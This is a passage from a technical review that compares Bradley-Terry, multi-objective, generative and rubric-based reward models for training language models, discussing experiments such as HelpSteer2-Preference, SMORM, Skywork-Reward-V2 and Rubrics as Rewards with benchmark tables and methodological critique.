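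Drago and colleagues' only experiment tests the model on a grid of 25 squares, using 5,000 comparisons per run from a simulated annotator that follows the model exactly. They did not test it on language models or with human annotators. With two goals, reaching a target and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones. When they added a third goal, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the learned rewards for the other two.

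## Which does better when the two are compared directly?

Bradley-Terry and multi-objective reward models usually differ in their training data, base model and size, so a gap between their benchmark scores can have several causes. A fair comparison needs the same prompts and answers labelled with both ratings and preferences. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators rated the two answers, then said which one they preferred and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used these labels in 2024 for the first comparison of the two kinds of model on matched data.

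### The same answers, rated and compared

Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better. For each pair, the team averaged the three preferences that were closest to each other. It dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and another 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference. The team tried two versions that use it, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths:

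margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose annotators call one answer much better than another and the model scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss is high because the gap is smaller than the 3-point margin, even though the model has the order right. If the model instead scores the better answer 3 points lower, the losses are 3.05, 6.00 and 9.15, so the scaled loss penalises bad mistakes most.

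The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair three times, so it can rank two answers differently from the ordinary loss when people disagree. If 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B much better, the ordinary loss scores A 0.41 higher, while the scaled loss scores B 0.69 higher. In this experiment the team averaged the annotators' verdicts before training, so few such conflicts remained in the data.

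All the models in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The scores are averages over the four main categories of the first RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
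| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The multi-objective model in the first row scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.3 points lower than the scaled one. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so either gap could be due to chance. The team concludes that the training approach matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

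The team chose its settings using RewardBench scores, which makes small gaps even harder to interpret. For each model, it tried three learning rates, evaluated several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest score. It also used RewardBench to choose the multi-objective model's five weights from a grid of about four million combinations.

The two types of model were also trained under different conditions. The regression models made two passes over the full HelpSteer2 data, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass over the two thirds of pairs that remained after filtering. More passes made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. Training a regression model took about three times as much computing time as training a Bradley-Terry model.

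### Ratings first, preferences second

Training on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences with the scaled loss gave the best result. The reverse order scored 92.2. When the team converted the ratings into preference pairs for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than the helpfulness model it started from. Direct choices therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, as one would expect if annotators often prefer one of two answers with equal ratings.

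The gain from adding preferences was only 0.7 points, and changes to the data had effects of similar size. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every annotation instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3. Removing 42 training prompts that shared a phrase with RewardBench prompts gave a score of 93.3. A last step, which moved the network's weights further in the direction of the second training stage, raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1, which led the leaderboard.

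### One network with two heads

Training on both kinds of label can also happen at the same time. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (July 2025), with a design they call SMORM. A shared language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, f(x, y), taken from its last layer. One linear layer, or head, turns that list into a single preference score, and another turns it into a score for each quality. The training objective adds the two usual losses:

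loss = −log σ(w · f(x, chosen) − w · f(x, rejected)) + Σ_k (v_k · f(x, y) − rating_k)²

Here w holds the weights of the preference head and v_k holds the weights of the head for quality k. The first term averages over preference pairs and the second over rated answers, which can come from different datasets. Both terms train the shared network.

A trained model can score an answer in three ways, each of which takes one pass through the network:

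- SMORM-F uses only the preference head.
- SMORM-L averages the scores for the separate qualities.
- SMORM-M averages the results of the two heads.

With HelpSteer2's ratings, the plain average in SMORM-L gives verbosity as much weight as correctness.

The next table compares these models' scores on the first RewardBench with those of models trained on one kind of label. The larger data setting has 400,000 preference pairs and 240,000 answers rated by GPT models. The smaller has 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2.

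| Base model and data | Bradley-Terry alone | Multi-objective alone | SMORM-F | SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Each head of the jointly trained model beat the separately trained model of the same kind, and the gains were much larger than NVIDIA's. The base models here are far smaller, and the separately trained models had more room to improve. The first two columns don't show which kind of label is better, because the two models were trained on different answers. Zhang and colleagues also copied the Bradley-Terry results from an earlier paper, so some of the gain could come from differences in training.

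A joint model is also trained on more labels than either of the other two models. In a cleaner test, the researchers derived the preference pairs from UltraFeedback's ratings, so the labels for all three models came from the same source. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the Bradley-Terry model scored 52.9, the multi-objective model 50.0, and the joint model 56.4 with its preference head and 56.3 with the average of its quality scores. This favours joint training, but guessing would score 50, so none of these models would be much use in practice.

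### The claim that 7B beats 70B

According to the abstract, joint training enables a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter one. This claim is based on scores of 89.0 for SMORM-L (7B) and 88.8 for NVIDIA's multi-objective Llama 3 model (70B) on the first RewardBench, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller model did better on Chat, and the larger one did better on Safety and Reasoning.

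Both models used the HelpSteer2 ratings, but the 7B model also used 40,000 preference pairs. For this comparison, the researchers trained a gating network like ArmoRM's on those pairs. SMORM-L scored 79.9 using the plain average with the same base model and data, so how the qualities are weighted seems to account for about 9 points. Matching a model ten times as large with so few ratings is still a good result. An 8B version also equalled ArmoRM's score, although ArmoRM was trained on 585,000 rated examples.

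### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues noticed that policies did about as well with SMORM-F as with SMORM-M, even though SMORM-F ignores the separate qualities. Their first theorem is meant to explain this. It gives a lower bound on the average of the quality scores:

average quality score ≥ c · preference score − ε

The constant c measures how strongly the ratings as a whole rise with the preference score, and ε accounts for the part of the ratings that the preference score doesn't predict.

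The theorem assumes that the qualities and the preference score are positively correlated in total. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that people usually choose answers with higher ratings. That is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The assumption also allows some qualities to fall as long as others make up for it. If the total correlation is zero, so is c, and the bound no longer depends on the preference score.

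Even when the assumption holds, a higher preference score does not guarantee higher quality scores. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an answer with a preference score of 4 must average at least 1 across the qualities, and one with a score of 2 must average at least 0. The first could average 1.2 and the second 3 without violating the theorem. The bound also applies only to the average, so a high score for verbosity could offset a low one for correctness.

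The bound becomes less useful as ε grows, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ε is small. In the proof, ε grows as the difference between chosen and rejected answers shrinks in the direction where they differ least. The last layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, and the answers may hardly differ in some of them, which would make ε very large. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, which may not lead to the same weights. Finally, it treats the network's features as given, so it would apply equally to two heads fitted separately on a frozen network and can't explain why joint training helps.

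The second theorem does address joint training. Each additional kind of label adds information about the shared network's weights, which makes the estimate of those weights less variable, so both heads should become more accurate. This assumes that a single set of weights fits both kinds of label and that training finds it. More preference pairs would also add information, so the theorem gives no reason to collect ratings instead.

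In the paper's experiments, the benefit depended on how much weight the rating loss received. At ten times the normal weight, the preference head did slightly worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model. At a hundredth of the normal weight, the quality scores did slightly worse than those of a plain multi-objective model. At the two settings in between, both heads improved.

### Comparing entries on RewardBench 2

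Leaderboards cover more models than these experiments but control for much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports RewardBench 2 scores in which the Bradley-Terry model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads QRM-Gemma-2-27B by 7.4 points and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B by 10.2. QRM and URM are often counted as multi-objective, although Zhang and colleagues list URM among the single-objective models. These gaps look less decisive when the comparison includes models that are more alike.

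| Reward model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3 |

QRM and URM each score less than 1 point higher than the older Skywork model of the same size and model family. The V2 successor to the older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 11 points higher than its predecessor, although both use a single score and differ mainly in their training data. The three V2 models in the table share their data and loss, but their results differ by almost 20 points depending on size. Data and base model therefore explain much more of the variation in this table than whether a model uses one score or several.

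QRM's small lead also does not carry over to other tests. Skywork's team compared several reward models derived from Gemma 2 27B on seven benchmarks. Its own original model had the highest average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. The team warns that this finding covers only one series of models.

Training details can matter as much as these design differences. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry model from Gemma 2 9B. It averaged 77.4 on RewardBench 2 over five runs, higher than both 27B models in the table.

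The source of the labels can also favour one model. On the first RewardBench, NVIDIA's best model trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 5.7 points on Chat Hard. *HelpSteer2-Preference* breaks this gap down by who labelled the test pairs. The gap was at most 2.2 points on pairs labelled by people, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included pairs judged by GPT-4, which may have helped its model predict GPT-4's labels. Both are Bradley-Terry models, so a gap this large can arise between models that produce the same kind of score.

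### How Skywork selected its pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the results of Skywork's V2 models mainly to how their data was selected. The team pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected from them in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge the answers. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked a subset, using search engines for factual claims and language models to run code. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, looked for human-checked pairs that the model ranked wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the pool. The team retrieved eight pairs for each one the model ranked wrongly, and three if the model gave the correct order a probability of 73%. Several language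 models labelled the retrieved pairs, with examples from the human annotators in the prompt. This stage produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involved no people. The team kept a pair only if its original label matched the preference of a reward model trained on human-checked data. The label also had to match either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models' judgement. The team kept 26 million pairs in all. An experimental version of the 8B model was also trained on the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2.

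The V2 models output a single score, but separate qualities influenced their training. The descriptions told annotators which qualities mattered for each prompt, so people weighted the qualities when they labelled the data.

Ablations, in which the team removed or changed one part of the procedure, suggest that this guidance helped. The next table shows benchmark averages, and each row adds human-labelled pairs to the same starting data.

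| Labelling method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and the answers | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw the descriptions | 72.1 |
| Annotators also used search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to the pairs themselves, but the total gain of 3.2 is too large for them to explain. In a related test, labels from language models without human examples added just 0.1 points.

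Adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve the starting model. With selected data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

These ablations show that better data can raise a Bradley-Terry model's score a lot, but none of them changed the loss or added separate scores, so a multi-objective model might gain as much from equally careful ratings. Skywork's team says it chose the Bradley-Terry form mainly for comparability and simplicity. The team also reports removing overlaps with benchmarks before each round, but Land and Bikel found that the 8B model's choices matched wrong benchmark labels unusually often. Some of the model's 11-point gain may therefore come from remaining overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

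### Work since the two comparisons

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated NVIDIA's comparison or SMORM. Newer designs tend to mix the two approaches. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues add random noise to an answer's known ratings and train a network to predict that noise, skipping any ratings a dataset lacks. The same network can also learn from preference pairs.

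*AdaJudge* (2026) keeps a single score but, like NVIDIA's scaled loss, gives more weight to strong preferences. It weights each pair by the square root of its preference strength, so a pair with strength 3 would count 1.7 times as much as one with strength 1, instead of three times. Its loss also puts less weight on pairs the model already orders correctly with confidence.

Plain Bradley-Terry training remains in use too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on Qwen2.5 72B that outputs one score and was trained on human preference pairs. Its developers found that one pass over the data worked better than longer training, as NVIDIA had found with HelpSteer2's preferences. They did not test the model against a multi-objective one, so this is evidence only of what developers choose.

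### Policies trained with each kind of reward model

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well policies trained with PPO perform, so the policies need to be compared directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* does this, though the comparison is far from matched. NVIDIA's team trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with PPO, once using its best Bradley-Terry model and once using the older multi-objective model from HelpSteer2. It also trained a policy using the Bradley-Terry model and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 (with an adjustment for length) and Arena Hard.

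| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena Hard (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO, multi-objective model | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, Bradley-Terry model | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| RLOO, Bradley-Terry model | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The Bradley-Terry model produced the better PPO policy, but it had several advantages. It was trained on both ratings and preferences, and its base model was the same as the policy's, which Malik and colleagues found helps in PPO. The multi-objective model was trained only on ratings and used an older base model. Its policy also gave shorter answers, and these Arena Hard scores are not adjusted for length. Changing the training algorithm while keeping the reward model fixed moved the Arena Hard score by 26 points, nearly three times as much as changing the reward model did under PPO.

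The same paper includes a more closely matched comparison using DPO, which needs no reward model. Policies trained on direct choices scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.8% on Arena Hard, compared with 32.6% and 47.7% for policies trained on pairs derived from ratings. This favours collecting choices when the aim is to train on pairs, but it doesn't show how well the original ratings would have worked in a regression model.

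Zhang and colleagues tested SMORM and the combined scores of two separate models in the same PPO and best-of-N experiments. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B on about 80,000 Skywork pairs and used HelpSteer2 ratings only for answers that also appeared in those pairs, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra answers. The policy was also Gemma 2B, and its prompts came from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. PPO used 20,000 of these prompts and no KL penalty. For best-of-N, the researchers sampled up to 405 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. The 7B gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

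Both SMORM-F and SMORM-M reached higher gold rewards than all the other models, with PPO and with best-of-N. GRM, which trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it, did well with PPO but lost gold reward as N grew. ODIN, which separates quality from length, showed the opposite pattern. When the reward models were built on Mistral 7B, the plain Bradley-Terry model no longer showed clear overoptimisation on unfamiliar prompts. SMORM still led, so its advantage doesn't depend on overoptimisation in the other models.

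In another test, GPT-4o compared answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. It preferred the SMORM-F policy to the plain Bradley-Terry policy in 71 to 76% of cases, depending on the training data, and to the GRM policy in 66 to 70%. The margins are large, but GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, and the comparison didn't adjust for length.

On SMORM's quality scores, training with the plain Bradley-Terry model raised only complexity and verbosity, while training with SMORM-F raised all five qualities. This fits the idea that ratings steer the policy away from padding, but the evidence is partly circular because the scores come from the same network that rewarded the SMORM-F policy.

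These policy tests didn't include a multi-objective model on its own, so they can't show that several scores are better than one. They do support using ratings during training. SMORM-F, which rewards the policy with a single number from a Bradley-Terry head, did about as well as the version that also uses the separate quality scores. A developer who has ratings could therefore use them to train the shared network and still give the policy one score.

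## Do generative and rubric-based reward models change the choice?

Bradley-Terry and multi-objective reward models both compute scores directly from the prompt and the answer. A generative reward model writes out a judgement first, and a rubric-based one checks the answer against a list of criteria. If generative and rubric-based models judge answers better and are affordable to run, the choice between one learned score and several matters less.

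### How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

A typical generative reward model reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict for A or B. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) write the probability of the whole judgement as the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The critique can therefore influence the verdict, but the model doesn't have to base its verdict on the critique.

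Most preference data contain only a label for the better answer, so developers usually train these models with GRPO. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are right, the right ones get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. Every token in a judgement gets the same adjustment, so a careful critique and a careless one get equal credit when they reach the same verdict. If all eight verdicts agree, the model learns nothing from the pair.

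Su and colleagues found that such training can also improve one subject at the expense of another. Training on mathematics lowered their model's accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. They instead trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then used the judges' token probabilities to guide a single model. This gave each token of the critique its own signal and improved average accuracy by about 5% relative to training on all subjects together.

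### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better of two answers without a sound reason, since guessing is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both answers factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. A human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. Training on labels alone would give the judge full credit for matching the human's choice, even though it missed those errors.

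The team measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes people's written critiques, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare these with critiques by several models. When a model's verdict was correct, its critique still failed to match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, an open generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. A mismatch isn't always an error, because a model's critique may identify a real fault that the reviewer didn't mention. The team also checked Gemini's comparisons against 49 hand-labelled critiques, and 45 were right.

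The remedy, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus to the reward. A wrong verdict still earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus up to 1 more if the main points of the judge's critique match those of the human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so a second network, MetaRM, is trained to predict the bonus for pairs that lack them. The team keeps updating MetaRM during training because the judge's critiques change.

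For the 7B judge, the paper reports an average of 64.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 without the bonus. But the seven published scores average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points.

The bonus made a larger difference to trained policies. Four language models compared answers from a policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge and one trained with the verdict-only judge. On average they chose the first policy in 52% of cases and the second in 39%, with a margin of 5 to 23 points depending on the model. The policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge also wrote shorter answers. On the coding test HumanEval+, a policy scored 86.0% when the RM-NLHF judge chose the best of eight answers. It scored 75.0% when the verdict-only judge chose, slightly below its 77.1% without selection.

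### Supervising each step

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, STEP-GRM, to write criteria for each pair of answers, decide which answer is better on each criterion or call a tie, and give an overall verdict. They measured all three steps against human feedback in HelpSteer3.

| Training | Final verdict correct (%) | Match with people's criteria (%) | Verdicts on matched criteria correct (%) |
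|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example judgements | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Then rewarding only the final verdict | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Then the full STEP-GRM method | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the final verdict made the verdicts more accurate but the reasons worse. The full method also rewards STEP-GRM for agreeing with a separate model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict. This discourages STEP-GRM from picking a winner first and then awarding it every criterion. Reference rubrics guide the choice of criteria during training. Another language model computed the measures in the last two columns, so they aren't direct human assessments.

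Better reasons improved accuracy on standard benchmarks only modestly. The 4B version averaged 79.7 on the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3 for verdict-only training.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward. It multiplies the reward for the verdict by the share of reference evidence that the judgement covers, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward. It also counts only as many claims as there are points in the reference evidence, to stop the model from listing dozens of differences in the hope of a match.

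Writing out reasons doesn't always help a judge. LMUnit, a scoring model described below, averaged 77.1 on three benchmarks when it scored answers directly and 70.0 when it wrote a rationale first. Raychev and colleagues used different judges to train creative-writing policies. With a trained 4B reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 Elo points on the gold judge's scale, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. By step 460, the reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached with an untrained version of the same judge.

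### A worked rubric

A rubric-based reward replaces the general question of which answer is better with a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model check each criterion and compute

reward = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. The table applies the published rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full dose, and answer B recommends 150 mEq but leaves out the calculation. The third column lists the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each class of criterion for training.

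| Criterion | Published weight | Training weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
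| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 0.9 for avoiding this | Yes | No |

With the published weights, both answers get 9 of 22 points, although A recommends about five times the reference dose. Without the last criterion, A would win 10 to 9. With the training weights, B wins 2.6 to 2.0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses another common formula, which gives credit for avoiding a penalty instead of subtracting points, but the two answers would still tie under that formula.

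Rubric-based scoring is multi-objective scoring with objectives that change from prompt to prompt. ArmoRM keeps the same 19 qualities and varies their weights, while a rubric varies both. As with any weighted sum, high scores on some criteria can hide a failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation" and describes an alternative in which an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them.

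Even with equal weights, some criteria can count more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad answers by different amounts on different criteria. If its scores are 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first counts four times as much. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this but discard the judge's confidence.

### Policies trained on rubrics

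Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rubric rewards, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge sees a rubric written without a reference | 32.0 |
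| Judge sees a rubric written from a reference | 35.9 |
| Judge sees a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points, and combining them added 12. HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%. None of these baselines is a trained Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better than a good scalar reward model.

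In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and chose a single rating. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but developers can't inspect or adjust how the judge weights the criteria. In a separate test, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria, so a full list of criteria mattered more than the labels.

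### LMUnit's learned weights

Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, train a language model to score an answer against any criterion written in plain language. They call each criterion a unit test. A version with 72 billion parameters came second in the published RewardBench 2 table, with a score of 82.1.

The 70B version scored 91.6 on the first RewardBench with one overall test, 90.5 with eight general tests weighted equally, and 93.5 with learned weights for those eight tests. The team learned the weights on half of RewardBench, so the 93.5 is partly fitted to the benchmark, although the team reports that the method also worked on held-out items.

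Tests written for each prompt did worse than general ones, especially on hard items. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite in policy training, where rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria. Their rubrics drew on reference answers, which may explain the difference. Without a reference, the model writing the criteria has to identify what a good answer contains.

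### Accuracy and cost against scalar models

Results from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* suggest that scalar models do better at small sizes. An older 8B scalar model from Skywork averaged 68.7 on the paper's seven benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the generative 7B RM-NLHF. The 32B RM-NLHF averaged 73.0, slightly above a 70B scalar model at 71.8 and below GPT-5 as a judge at 74.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models benefit more from size, but the models also differ in training data and base model.

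Their comparison omits Skywork's V2 models, as do the tables for STEP-GRM and RightDiff. Among versions built on Qwen3-8B, Skywork V2 scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, RightDiff 76.1 and STEP-GRM 75.7. Skywork used far more preference pairs than the other two, so the gap doesn't establish which form is better, but a generative verdict doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

The difference in computation is clearer. A scalar model scores 16 answers in 16 passes. Comparing them all in pairs takes 120 judgements, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. Rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' data average 7.5 criteria, so checking each criterion separately for 16 answers also takes 120 checks. *IRPM* (2026) describes schemes that need fewer comparisons, such as a knockout tournament or comparing every answer with one reference. In *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from rankings against a set of anchor answers,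 results improved with more anchors and more computation per judgement, so reducing either may lower the quality of the policy.

Coarse ratings also produce ties. Seven equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only eight totals, and a scale from 1 to 10 allows ten, so among 16 answers some must tie. That is appropriate when the answers are equally good, but GRPO can't train a model to prefer one tied answer over another. LMUnit reduces ties by averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 5, the result is 4.4.

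Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared policies directly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs labeled by different reward models. The average win rate on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval was 48.8% with the 8B STEP-GRM, 47.1% with a Skywork scalar model, 46.9% with the 4B STEP-GRM and 42.2% with ArmoRM. The 8B STEP-GRM's advantage over the Skywork model is small, and the experiment can't isolate the benefit of supervising the reasons because it doesn't include a verdict-only version of STEP-GRM.

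### A distribution of scores

A judge can also represent uncertainty without generating text. The diffusion model by Wang and colleagues starts from random noise and refines it into a set of ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of ratings, which can have separate peaks when people disagree. On HelpSteer2, the model produced several peaks for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings.

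The spread is most useful when the system can skip uncertain pairs. Dropping the 30% most uncertain pairs raised accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the system had to choose an answer every time, penalising uncertain scores added less than 0.4 points.

A policy trained with the average of the diffusion model's distribution as its reward scored 74.8 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 71.5 for a policy trained with ArmoRM and 73.6 for one trained with a Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench 2, however, the diffusion model itself scored 65.6, slightly below ArmoRM's 66.5. The diffusion model doesn't need to write a critique, but taking one sample instead of 32 lowered its score to 56.5.

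### Bradley-Terry losses inside the newer models

Several of these systems still use the Bradley-Terry rule. LMUnit's training loss combines a loss for generating text, a loss for matching ratings, and the usual log loss on the difference between two scores. Adding the log loss raised the 70B version's average from 81.0 to 81.7 but slightly lowered the 8B version's. The diffusion model adds the same loss when it learns from preference pairs, and *IRPM* extends the rule to comparisons between groups.

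Judges such as RM-NLHF and STEP-GRM don't need the Bradley-Terry model, because their training rewards a correct verdict directly. They still learn from preference pairs, whose labels contain disagreement and bias. Developers may also bring the Bradley-Terry assumption back when they use the verdicts. For example, policies were trained on STEP-GRM's choices with DPO, whose loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model.
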